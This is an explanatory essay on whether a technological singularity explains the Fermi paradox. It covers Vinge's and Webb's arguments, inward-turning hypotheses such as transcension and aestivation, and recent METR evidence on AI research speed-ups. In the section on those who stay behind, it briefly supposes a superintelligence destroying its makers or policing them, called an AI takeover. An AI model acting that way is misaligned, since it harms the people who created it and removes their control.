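# The technological singularity as a solution to the Fermi paradox

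## What the singularity solution claims

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that many technological civilizations exist and the absence of any sign of them. One proposed solution is that every technological civilization sooner or later creates minds greater than its own and then disappears from view. This solution borrows the idea of a technological singularity. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave that name to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which change is too fast and too strange for earlier models to predict. The physicist Stephen Webb lists the solution as number 47, "They Hit the Singularity", in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens . . . Where Is Everybody?* (2015), a catalogue of seventy-five answers to the paradox, but he does not accept it.

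### The paradox

In the summer of 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi was at lunch with colleagues at Los Alamos, and the talk had been about flying saucers. Out of the blue he asked where everybody was. Fermi had a gift for working out rough quantities in his head, and his colleagues realized that the question was a serious one. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Stephen Webb on Where Are the Aliens?*, a podcast interview, Webb supposes that Fermi had gone through something like what astronomers now call the Drake equation:

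N = R × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

N is the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that someone could detect now. R is the number of stars that form each year, f<sub>p</sub> the share of stars with planets, and n<sub>e</sub> the number of planets per system that could support life. The next three factors are the shares of those planets on which life starts, intelligence evolves, and a communicating technology appears. L is the number of years that such a civilization makes its presence known. Astronomers have good values for the early factors but almost none for the late ones. Optimistic values give a very large N, but Webb concedes that a pessimist can pick values that make the paradox go away.

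A large N is puzzling mainly because the Galaxy is so old, at more than ten billion years. It is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in about a million years. A single launch could in time reach the whole Galaxy if the craft were a self-replicating probe, which builds copies of itself from local material. If every probe makes two copies, thirty-seven rounds give more than a hundred billion probes, about one per star on the lower estimates. Allowing for stops along the way, spreading across the Galaxy might take a few million years, less than a thousandth of its age.

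A civilization well ahead of ours could also produce the energy needed. Webb cites a calculation by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg for a civilization that takes apart a planet like Mercury and surrounds its star with solar collectors. Six hours of the star's output would be enough to send probes across the Galaxy and on to other galaxies. Webb doesn't call this likely, but if there are many civilizations, only one of them has to do it.

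Some authors reply that expansion would be slow or patchy, and Earth may sit in a pocket the settlers missed. A discussion on Centauri Dreams (2012), a website about interstellar flight, describes computer models that count against this. In several models covering 250,000 years, the largest empty pocket inside settled space was about 30 light years across. Humans have been broadcasting radio for over a century, so a pocket that small would hardly have hidden us.

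Astronomers have looked for more than sixty years without finding a single undisputed sign of an extraterrestrial civilization, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes in *Once we can see them, it's too late*. Such a sign would be a technosignature, which is any observable trace of technology, such as a radio signal or the waste heat of large structures. According to Carmona (2026), in *Cellular Cosmic Isolation*, a Breakthrough Listen radio search of 97 nearby galaxies, reported in early 2024, found no compelling technosignature. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson gave that name to whatever stops nearly all dead matter from ever giving rise to visible, expanding civilizations.

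### Vinge's argument

Vinge's best-known argument is about humans, not aliens. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, describes four ways in which science might produce a greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and smarter than any person. A large network and its users might together form a superhuman intelligence. People might become so closely connected to machines that they count as superhuman themselves. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and Vinge concluded from the steady trend in hardware that he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

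This would differ from any other invention because the new minds could take over the inventing. Vinge compares the change to the rise of humans among the animals. Natural selection works through trials in the world over generations, whereas people can test possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would leave us about as far behind as we have left the animals. It could also design a better mind than itself, which could design an even better one, each in less time than the last. Vinge credits the mathematician I. J. Good with recognizing this in the 1960s. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would also beat them at designing machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

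Speed alone would not make such minds unknowable. Vinge uses the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that merely runs faster, perhaps a million times faster. We could presumably make some sense of its aims, if not keep up with them. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind. Run a dog's mind at enormous speed, he suggests, and it is doubtful that a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight. When he describes the singularity as a point where our old models fail, he is thinking mostly of minds that stand to us as we stand to the dog. (The singularity solution needs these as well. Aliens who were only quick would be no harder to understand than other aliens.)

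Vinge's most important claim for the Fermi paradox is that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argues that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage over competitors, so a government that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else makes them first. He allows that the singularity might be impossible. Brains might do far more computing than most researchers believed in 1993, or engineers might fail to automate the design work that further progress requires. In that case, hardware performance would level off and no superhuman intelligence would emerge.

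### From computers to silence

Webb takes this argument and applies it to everyone in the Galaxy. In steps, his Solution 47 runs as follows:

1. Every technological civilization builds computers.
2. Computers lead, sooner or later, to a singularity.
3. The beings that emerge from a singularity are beyond our understanding.
4. Therefore we see nobody.

The premise about computers is the safest of these. People who search for alien radio signals already assume that aliens have radio telescopes, and Webb thinks it would be odd to assume they don't also have computers.

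Webb relies on Vinge's idea of a runaway process to get from computers to a singularity. The power of computer chips has doubled about every eighteen months, and that interval would shrink once machines design their own successors, until the last stretch might take only hours. Webb adds that this process is something like a universal law. That is a stronger claim than Vinge's 1993 argument, which was that the singularity is unavoidable because human governments and companies compete. A species that had no rivalries, or had settled them under a single authority, would not face the same pressure.

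In the Drake equation, the solution is a claim about L. If civilizations stay visible for a century instead of a million years, N falls by a factor of ten thousand, whatever the values of the other factors. That would largely explain the radio silence. The absence of probes is harder to explain, because self-replicating probes would keep copying themselves after their makers lost interest. So the solution also requires the singularity to come before any civilization launches one. Humans fit the pattern so far, having used radio for a little over a century and launched no self-replicating probes.

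The main gap in the argument is the step from "incomprehensible" in the third line to "undetectable" in the fourth. Our telescopes could detect something that we don't understand. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described the events after a singularity as being "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". But an opera house takes up ground, draws current and gives off heat whether or not a flatworm understands opera. Similarly, if a superintelligence (a mind, artificial or enhanced, that far exceeds its makers in nearly every intellectual task) uses energy on a large scale, there should be waste heat to find, whatever its goals.

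The singularity solution needs a further premise about what post-singularity beings do. The usual one is that they turn inward, losing interest in expansion and contact. John Smart's transcension hypothesis is a detailed version of this, in which advanced civilizations become ever denser and more efficient until they end in black-hole-like conditions. Another possibility is that the beings are in plain sight and we mistake them for part of nature. Vinge once suggested that people might not recognize a superhuman intelligence on Earth as an intelligence at all, and might see only another natural force. The same could be true in space, but it is hard to see how astronomers could test the idea, because if the supposed engineering looks exactly like physics, no observation will count for or against it.

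Webb does credit Solution 47 with one advantage: it seems to avoid requiring every civilization to share a motive or a misfortune, since civilizations may want anything as long as they compute. Many other answers to the paradox do require this, for example that all civilizations destroy themselves or decide against spaceflight. Webb has always found such answers implausible because a single exception would be enough to fill the Galaxy. In his interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he adds that at a high enough level of technology, the exception could be a small group or even one individual.

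I would be a real advantage if the argument ended with computing.

### How much of this is Vinge's

Webb calls the result Vinge's explanation of the Fermi paradox. In his notes he cites the 1993 essay and says that Vinge has explored the singularity in novels and short stories, but doesn't name any. Vinge doesn't give this explanation in the essay or mention the paradox. He comes closest when he says that science-fiction writers once thought of galactic empires as something for posthumans, and now had to think the same of interplanetary ones. If anything, this implies that the empires would still exist, but that posthumans would run them.

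In Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people who have spent centuries in stasis fields emerge to find no other humans on Earth. One of them has spent most of nine thousand years exploring the Galaxy alone. She has learned that intelligent life is extremely rare, and that the two extinct civilizations she found had vanished much as humanity did. Vinge nudges the reader towards a singularity as the explanation but never confirms it, and an alien attack remains possible. A columnist at Reactor (2008) counts the book as a singularity answer to the Fermi paradox, arguing that if all the aliens have singularities and go away, that fits what we see. It does fit, but in the novel the rarity of intelligent life already explains much of the absence of aliens.

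Vinge used a different answer in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). As SF Encyclopedia's *Fermi Paradox* summarizes it, Earth lies in a "Slow Zone" of the Galaxy where true AI and faster-than-light travel are close to impossible, and the interesting civilizations are farther out.

Vinge made the connection outside fiction in an interview with *Wired*. "I think the singularity may explain Fermi's paradox," he told Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*. He described two long-standing theories, that civilizations exterminate themselves and that they are "so weird there's no way to interact with them", and said he had come to take the second more seriously because he could see humans becoming weird too. This is the clearest statement of the idea in Vinge's own words, but it is modest, since he says "may" and claims only that we can't interact with such beings, not that we couldn't see them.

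Three years later, Vinge was less enthusiastic about this solution. Hanson had invited critics to comment on the singularity in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), and Vinge wrote in his replies that intelligence as a self-lethal adaptation would explain the paradox "better than the Singularity". He also softened his position on whether superhuman minds would be unknowable. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was prepared to defend a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be harder to understand than progress in the past. He now found it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be not much deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. If so, the third step of Solution 47 looks much weaker.

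The idea of the singularity is Vinge's. He also argued that humans can't avoid it and tentatively suggested that it might explain why we haven't detected other civilizations. The full argument, which starts with computers, generalizes to a universal law, and uses that law to explain the empty sky, is Webb's reconstruction.

Vinge continued to see some link between the singularity and the paradox. His slides for a 2005 talk to the USENIX conference include the bare heading "The Singularity as the dual of Fermi's Paradox". He probably meant that asking about other civilizations across space resembles asking about the future of our own across time, as he remarked in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009). He told McCauley of the solution to the paradox, "I have no idea what the answer is."

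He also did not assume that a singularity would keep anyone at home. In the 2007 talk he argued that settlements beyond Earth were humanity's best hope of long-term survival, and said that the stars could be reached even at fairly low speeds, given enough time. For readers who might take this as a way around the singularity, he added that space settlement would probably be important in singularity scenarios too, in forms we cannot imagine.

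## Why a civilization might turn inward after a singularity

Solution 47 doesn't explain why a superintelligence would stay at home and keep quiet. Other authors have proposed reasons, mostly of three kinds. Some expect advanced minds to become ever denser, some expect them to go wherever computing is most efficient, and some expect them to lose the motives that make expansion attractive to us. Each explanation has to account for the absence of probes as well as the radio silence.

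### Density

The futurist John Smart gives the most detailed account in his 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis*. He accepts that advanced civilizations go through a singularity but thinks we can predict where it leads them. He starts from a trend he calls STEM compression, in which each unit of computation uses less and less space, time, energy and matter. In his catalogue entry on the hypothesis, Webb illustrates the trend with cities. About a fifth of humanity lived in cities in 1910, and more than half did by 2010. Cities seem to produce more wealth and innovation per head than the countryside, and companies fit still more information processing into less space.

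This trend toward compression could go much further. Universe Today discusses Smart's idea alongside a scale by the cosmologist John Barrow, which ranks civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from objects their own size down through genes, molecules and atoms to the structure of space and time. Webb points out that a human being is thirty-five powers of ten larger than the smallest length in quantum physics, while the observable universe is only twenty-six powers of ten larger than a human being. Smart thinks compression stops only at the densest thing physics allows, something like a black hole.

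A black hole would also be a good place to wait for news. A clock held still near one runs slower than a distant clock, by the factor

√(1 − r<sub>s</sub>/r)

where r is the distance from the centre and r<sub>s</sub> is the radius of the horizon, the surface from which nothing returns. One percent outside the horizon the factor is about a tenth, so ten years of outside events go by in each local year. Closer in, the ratio grows without limit. Smart supposes that a civilization that has learned all it can from its surroundings will be short of new information, and near a horizon it could collect what the rest of the universe produces with the least delay. Black holes in a galaxy also merge over enormous spans of time. For civilizations near the horizon those spans would be short, so they could eventually meet and pool what they know. Smart told Universe Today that black holes might serve as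 energy sources, as lenses and even as seeds of new universes too.

However, a civilization that used a black hole to fast-forward through time would face hotter radiation, because radiation falling towards the hole gains energy by the same factor that slows the clocks. If a million years passed outside for each year the civilization experienced, the faint background radiation of space, normally at 2.7 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero), would reach it at 2.7 million K. Anyone who stayed outside would also have a million years to think for every year the civilization had.

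Smart claims that all advanced intelligence ends in transcension, so its attractions alone are not enough for his argument. He borrows from evolutionary developmental biology, which separates the unpredictable from the predictable in living things. A fly embryo reliably becomes a fly, for example, even though nobody could have predicted that flies would evolve. Smart proposes that the universe develops as well as evolves, and that the move into "inner space" is one of its developmental steps. *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) goes further, suggesting that intelligence everywhere may be "developmentally-fated" to go this way, gaining in feeling and consciousness as it shrinks. Smart regards civilizations that stay in ordinary space as developmental failures and expects very few of them.

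Webb isn't convinced. He counted 66 "if"s, 6 "assume"s and 3 "presumably"s in a ten-page paper, and he objects that the supposed inevitability also depends on the universe having a life cycle. The analogy with embryos is weak on the point Smart most needs, which is reliability. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has worked on their genes over many generations. For universes to be reliable in the same way, they would have to reproduce and pass on their traits. Smart suggests that they might do so through black holes, but nobody has observed it.

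He predicts that as each civilization passes through its singularity, its radio and television leakage should stop, and later the signs of life in its planet's atmosphere should disappear. The oldest civilizations should be in the inner part of the Galaxy's habitable zone, the ring where conditions suit life, so fewer planets should show signs of life there than farther out. The edge of this depleted region should move outward over time. A good census of living planets could refute this, unlike most answers to the paradox. Confirming it would be harder, because supernovae and gamma-ray bursts also threaten life more towards the centre, as Ćirković and Bradbury note in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), and could explain a shortage of living planets there.

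Smart also mentions the philosopher Clément Vidal's suggestion that astronomers look for intelligence at black holes that are pulling matter off a companion star. Astronomers know of dozens of systems in which a dense object pulls matter off a star, and Webb thinks none of them requires aliens as an explanation. But he would be suspicious of a black hole of one solar mass in such a system, because the remnant of a dead star becomes a black hole only if it has more than about three times the mass of the Sun.

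A civilization could still launch probes as it turns inward. Smart argues that one-way messages and probes would make the civilizations that receive them more alike, leaving everyone with less to learn when they merge. Advanced civilizations might therefore forbid both. So even if the physics of transcension is right, the absence of probes depends on every civilization following a moral rule.

### Cheap computation

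Another group of authors agrees that a superintelligence will care mostly about computation, and asks what computation costs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit. A bit has two possible states and an erased bit has only one, so erasure lowers the computer's entropy (roughly, its disorder), and the entropy of something else must rise by at least as much. If the computer sheds that entropy as heat into surroundings at temperature T, the minimum energy is

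E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, 300 K, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, it is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J. The same energy therefore erases about 111 times as many bits in the cold, which is simply 300 divided by 2.7.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković and the futurist Robert Bradbury based their migration hypothesis on the inverse relation between a computer's temperature and the computing it can do per unit of energy. They assume, following the historian Steven Dick, that knowledge and intelligence become the driving concern of advanced cultures. Starlight keeps everything in the inner Galaxy warmer than the background radiation, so civilizations would move their computers out to the cold rim. Far from the centre, starlight weakens with the square of the distance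 R, and the temperature of a solid object falls as 1/√R. Computing per unit of energy therefore rises only as √R, so a civilization has to go four times as far out to double it. Matter also becomes scarce at the rim, which limits how far out it is useful to go.

Ćirković and Bradbury think the benefits of the journey would soon outweigh the resources it used, because these civilizations would be compact and long-lived and could travel slowly. They compare the result to a city-state rather than an empire. Scattering parts of a civilization across the Galaxy would gain it nothing, since signals between them would take years to arrive. They make an exception for the simplest drones, which is awkward for their argument because a self-replicating probe doesn't need constant contact with home.

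If civilizations do turn inward after a singularity, radio searches of nearby stars will keep finding nothing. Infrared telescopes might do better, especially if astronomers looked for waste heat from large structures around the edges of nearby spiral galaxies.

Ćirković and Bradbury assume that civilizations will tend to maximize the efficiency of their information processing, whatever their biology and culture. They call this the most controversial of their eight assumptions and defend it by saying that a society devoted to pleasure and a society devoted to achievement would both want all the computing they could get.

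The physical case for migrating is also weaker than it looks from the factor of 111, because most of that gain comes from leaving a warm planet, which a civilization can do without leaving its neighbourhood. By Ćirković and Bradbury's own figures for starlight and background radiation near the Sun, a large black object drifting between the stars here would settle at about 3.5 K. Moving it somewhere at 2.7 K would improve its efficiency by less than 30 percent.

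Cold computing is also slow, because a computer has to radiate away all the power it uses and cold objects radiate weakly. A sphere the size of the Earth at 3 K could get rid of less than a gigawatt, about the output of one large power station. We would never notice it, which fits the hypothesis. But a civilization that wanted to compute a lot, and efficiently, would need either enormous radiators or a lot of time. The radiators would make it easier to find, since even the most advanced civilization can't avoid producing waste, as the astrophysicist Avi Loeb told Universe Today.

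Smart and Ćirković start from much the same premise, that advanced civilizations are small, machine-based and devoted to processing information. Smart proposes that they move into black holes, and Ćirković that they move to the galaxy's rim, away from the violent regions where black holes feed. A need for cold doesn't settle which of them is right. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) states that the horizon of a very large black hole is at present far colder than the background radiation, so it might be the better place to dump heat. If the same premise can lead to either destination, we can't infer much from it about what a civilization would do.

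Sandberg and his co-authors suggest that advanced civilizations are aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season, so that they can compute more when the universe is colder. A mind that can pause itself wouldn't experience the delay. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule saved until then would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now.

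The aestivation hypothesis involves only a partial inward turn, because civilizations first expand to secure raw materials and then go quiet. Sandberg and colleagues concede that civilizations that went dormant without ever expanding would not resolve the paradox. They also predict that we should find dormant civilizations preventing processes that waste resources they could use later. Starlight seems to be such a waste, so the fact that stars still shine counts against the hypothesis, unless stars are not worth putting out.

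Both arguments from temperature apply to only some of what a computer does. In principle, computation that discards no information needs no minimum amount of energy. A computer still has to erase bits when it prepares fresh memory or corrects errors, so the energy needed for erasure never falls to zero, but it could be a small part of the total.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a more basic mistake. To erase a bit, a computer needs somewhere to put the entropy, and that doesn't have to be the background radiation. Take two objects at different temperatures. An engine running between them can power the erasures and push the entropy into the colder object until the temperatures are equal. The most bits it can erase is

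(S<sub>max</sub> − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the two objects at the start and S<sub>max</sub> is their entropy once they have evened out. The temperature of deep space does not appear in the formula. Today's universe is full of matter that is out of balance in this way, so a civilization can use it now and lose nothing.

Waiting helps only once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every imbalance in it. Until then, Bennett and colleagues conclude, the cooling of the universe is one more reason to take over matter, even if it is cold and inert, because a civilization can use a little insulation to enclose some of the background radiation and put entropy there too. Their reply probably weakens the case for moving to the galactic rim, which assumes that the temperature of the surroundings determines how much energy computing takes. The reply also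 reverses the argument from efficiency, since a civilization that cared only about computation would have good reason to expand.

### Changed motives

The remaining explanations are that a civilization may no longer want to expand. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue in *Scientific American*'s "Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It" that biological intelligence may be only a brief phase before machines take over, and that this may be why we haven't found anyone. Machines designed by other machines would not have been shaped by the natural selection that made animals compete for territory. Ćirković and Bradbury likewise expect the drive to expand to lose its relevance once evolution is no longer biological. Such machines would give astronomers little to look for, though they would not need Earth-like planets and might be somewhere nobody has searched.

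But a mind with no urge to spread can still have reasons to do it. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, which would be as true for a machine as for an animal. Selection could also start again among machines that copy themselves, because those that make the most copies become the most common, whatever their designers intended. Rees himself, in his foreword to Webb's catalogue, imagined life from Earth spreading through the Galaxy in a post-human era.

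Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, describe a change of motive that requires no superintelligence. By "singularity" they mean a crisis of runaway growth. The productivity and energy use of cities rise faster than in proportion to their population, and growth that feeds on itself like this heads for infinity at a finite date. In the simplest case a population N grows at the rate

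dN/dt = aN²

where a is a constant. Starting from N₀, it becomes infinite at time 1/(aN₀). No real city gets there. It either collapses or comes up with an innovation that resets the clock, and the resets have to come more and more often.

Wong and Bartlett think that a planet whose people are all connected behaves like one global city, and that its crises will eventually arrive faster than its innovations. The civilization then burns out, unless it sees the danger in time and gives up growth for stability and well-being. In that case it no longer aims to expand and would be hard to detect from a distance. Their argument extends a pattern found in human cities to every civilization in the Galaxy. It also fits poorly with Solution 47, because Vinge's superintelligence would greatly speed up innovation, and faster innovation postpones the crisis.

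In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant* that good advice from AI might be enough to keep a civilization at home. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026), Popov argues that civilizations become too complex for their members to steer, so they hand more of their large decisions to AI. If the main motives for spreading across the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational adviser will recommend against it. This would explain why no other civilization has visited us, but it is a weaker explanation for why we haven't detected any, since a well-advised society could still run radars and heavy industry on its home planet.

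Ivliev accepts that an AI might veto expeditions made for glory, but replies that what is rational depends on the goal. Some human plans for space already have little to do with romance, such as SpaceX's proposal for up to a million data-centre satellites. An AI that decided against building an empire might still approve a small probe carrying archives and genomes, as insurance against a disaster at home. Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at one percent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ J, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre in nine hours at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

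He writes the condition for sending such backups as

pV > c

where V is the value that a civilization puts on its own survival and heritage, p is the chance per billion years that a disaster in one place wipes it out, and c is the cost of the backups. The formula is too generous to the backups. It assumes that they remove the whole risk, and it leaves out the danger that a distant copy might grow into a rival. But c is so small that there is plenty of room for corrections like these.

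Ivliev makes the same reply to Smart. A civilization that does all its thinking beside one black hole could lose everything in a single accident, so it too would benefit from a copy elsewhere. He thinks transcension only partly explains where a civilization puts its resources. Most of those resources might well go inward, but a tiny fraction would be enough to build the probes.

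## Would every civilization disappear?

Webb raises three objections to Solution 47. A singularity may never happen. If it does, a superintelligence would probably colonize the Galaxy faster than its makers could. And anyone who chose not to change would remain, and could still explore and look for other civilizations. He concludes that a singularity "exacerbates" the Fermi paradox rather than explaining it.

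### Slow software

Webb's doubts about whether a singularity will happen are mostly about software. Writing in 2015, he accepted that hardware was still doubling in power every eighteen months but saw no similar improvement in software. His word processor had gained features he never used, and the creator of TeX, the program that typeset his book, had stopped developing it years before. He knew that neither program had anything to do with an intelligence explosion, but he thought people might not be clever enough to write software that could cause one, and that we might end up with enormously powerful machines without self-awareness.

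Evidence from late 2026 goes against him. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, five times as fast as Webb's figure for chips. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in what models can do in recent years, so bigger computers are not the main reason for it.

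A runaway process also requires AI to speed up AI research, and there is now some evidence of that too. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's findings: capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck ahead.

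This doesn't make an explosion certain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models add to the total research effort, which then produces better models. Progress keeps accelerating only if each cycle returns more than went into it, and Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent that. Models are also weaker at tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

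So slow progress in software is no longer a good reason to doubt the singularity, but the economic, political and social obstacles Webb mentions remain. They matter for the Fermi paradox because Solution 47 requires every civilization to reach a singularity, and our own progress is evidence about only one planet. A civilization that stopped short would still be an ordinary technological civilization with very good computers. The powerful machines without self-awareness that Webb describes might be enough for it to build self-replicating probes.

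### A superintelligence with uses for matter

Webb next objects that even if the singularity happens, we can still ask, as Fermi might have, where the superintelligences are. We can't know what they want, but the same is true of any very advanced aliens, and astronomers still search for civilizations that use the energy of whole galaxies. A superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics, and Webb presumes that it would make rational economic decisions. It would have the same reasons to colonize the Galaxy as an ordinary civilization, and it would colonize it more efficiently.

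One reply is that some physical advantage, such as denser or more efficient computation, leads every advanced mind to turn inward. Another is that a faster mind has less reason to travel. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a probe at a tenth of the speed of light takes 42 years to reach it. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience the trip as 42 million years. It might reasonably decide that nothing out there was worth the wait, especially with a planetary system's worth of material nearby.

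I think this is the better reply, but it works only against trips that somebody is waiting for. A self-replicating probe needs no supervision, and its makers could sleep through the journey, as in the aestivation hypothesis. Webb's objection shows that intelligence alone gives no reason to stay at home, though it doesn't prove that any particular superintelligence would expand. The solution therefore still needs a reason that applies to every superintelligence.

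### Those who stay behind

Webb points out that even if every superintelligence withdraws, perhaps into other dimensions or universes of its own making, many people might decline to take part. They might then be to the superintelligence what bacteria are to us, but bacteria dominated the Earth two billion years ago and by many measures still do. People who stayed behind could carry on as before, including trying to contact others like themselves.

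The comparison with bacteria is slightly too reassuring. Humans leave most bacteria alone because we can't do much about them and most don't get in our way, but we are less tolerant of animals that compete with us for land. A superintelligence might destroy its makers, which would be an AI takeover, or let them live but stop them from launching machines that would convert nearby planets into more machines. However, a superintelligence that policed its neighbours for millions of years would still be interested in the outside world. If it were indifferent, it would not stop the people left behind from spreading into space.

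A defender of Solution 47 could answer that they wouldn't stay ordinary for long. By Vinge's argument, competition would push them towards a second singularity, and their descendants towards a third. Each group would then have only a short time to explore. Still, every round would give somebody another chance to launch a probe before the next withdrawal.

### Counting the exceptions

Solution 47 depends on a shared motive after all, because the singularity leads to silence only if every superintelligence loses interest in expanding and everyone left behind stays at home or is unable to leave. Astronomers call this reliance on universal choices the "monocultural fallacy", a term that Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, credits to Jason Wright and colleagues.

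Smart's figures show how demanding this is. He estimates that the Galaxy may contain as many as 2.25 billion advanced technological civilizations. If one in a million of them expands, there are 2,250 exceptions. More generally, if each of N civilizations independently has a chance p of expanding, the chance that none does is

(1 − p)<sup>N</sup> ≈ e<sup>−pN</sup>

The chance of no exceptions is 50 percent when pN equals ln 2, or about 0.69. If N is 2.25 billion, p is then about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in three billion. For a 95 percent chance of an empty Galaxy, p would have to be about thirteen times smaller.

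The calculation's weak point is its assumption that civilizations behave independently. Physics is the same everywhere, and our uncertainty about where technology leads doesn't mean that civilizations end up in different places. Suppose there is a ten percent chance that some physical incentive turns every civilization inward. Then the chance of an empty Galaxy is at least ten percent, however many civilizations there are. This is the right reply for Smart to make, and it shifts the argument from the number of civilizations to physics. But the incentive has to be strong enough to make sending even one probe a bad idea for every civilization, even if the probe takes few resources, and none of the proposed advantages of density or cold is close to that strong.

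A single authority ruling each civilization would also help, by reducing the number of groups that could launch a probe. If a thousand groups in every civilization could launch one, each group's chance of doing so would have to be below 3 × 10⁻¹³. With one ruler per civilization, the limit rises back to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But all 2.25 billion rulers would still have to take control before anyone in their civilization launched a probe, and then decide against launching one themselves.

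### Other galaxies

Webb also complains that transcension has to hold in neighbouring galaxies. Kipping's paper shows how far this extends. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler had argued that because no probes have overrun the Galaxy, nobody in it has ever launched the aggressive kind. Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, applies the argument to the whole universe with a model that has only three parameters. These are the rate λ at which a galaxy produces a wave of self-spreading technology, the speed of the wave, and the earliest date at which waves can start. Any galaxy that a wave reaches permanently stops producing observers like us. The share of galaxies filled by today is then

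f = 1 − e<sup>−kλ</sup>

where k depends on the speed, the starting date and the spacing of galaxies, and allows for the expansion of the universe. When waves do most of the filling, k grows with the cube of the speed.

Kipping takes 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang as a plausible starting date, because the Earth took roughly that long to produce us. With waves moving at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if only one galaxy in a million had ever started one. Near the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. A more cautious starting date of 7.3 billion years, which allows time for the oldest known rocky planets to form, raises the requirement for the slower waves only to one galaxy in 240,000. Multiplying λ by only ten takes the universe from half full to 99.9 percent full.

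If every galaxy had as many civilizations as Smart gives for ours, a million galaxies would hold about 2 × 10¹⁵. If only one in every 2 × 10¹⁵ civilizations were an exception, the exceptions could still fill half the universe, even with slow probes.

Kipping cautions that our existence may not show that empty regions are common, because if filled regions contain nobody like us, we would find ourselves in an empty one however rare those were. Under the self-indication assumption, universes with more observers get more weight. If observers and waves arise from the same process, the weight on a given rate λ is proportional to λe<sup>−kλ</sup>, which is greatest when about 63 percent of the universe is full. On that view, somebody probably does expand, and we are among those the waves haven't reached. Philosophers disagree about whether to use this assumption. The model also doesn't cover civilizations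 that spread but leave living planets alone.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues reach a related result from a different starting point in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call a civilization "loud" if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it controls, and "quiet" otherwise. They assume life must pass through several very unlikely steps to reach our level. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within time T grows as Tⁿ, so most advanced life should arise late, on planets that last much longer than ours. With six steps, their middle estimate, humanity looks surprisingly early.

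"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that we appeared early because civilizations like ours can only arise in space that loud civilizations, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy, have not yet taken. The paper uses the history of life on Earth to estimate how many unlikely steps lead to such a civilization. To estimate how often loud civilizations arise, it assumes that our date is a typical one for them to begin. It infers their speed from the fact that we see none in the sky. If they expand at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, so few observers ever see one coming. On these assumptions, loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

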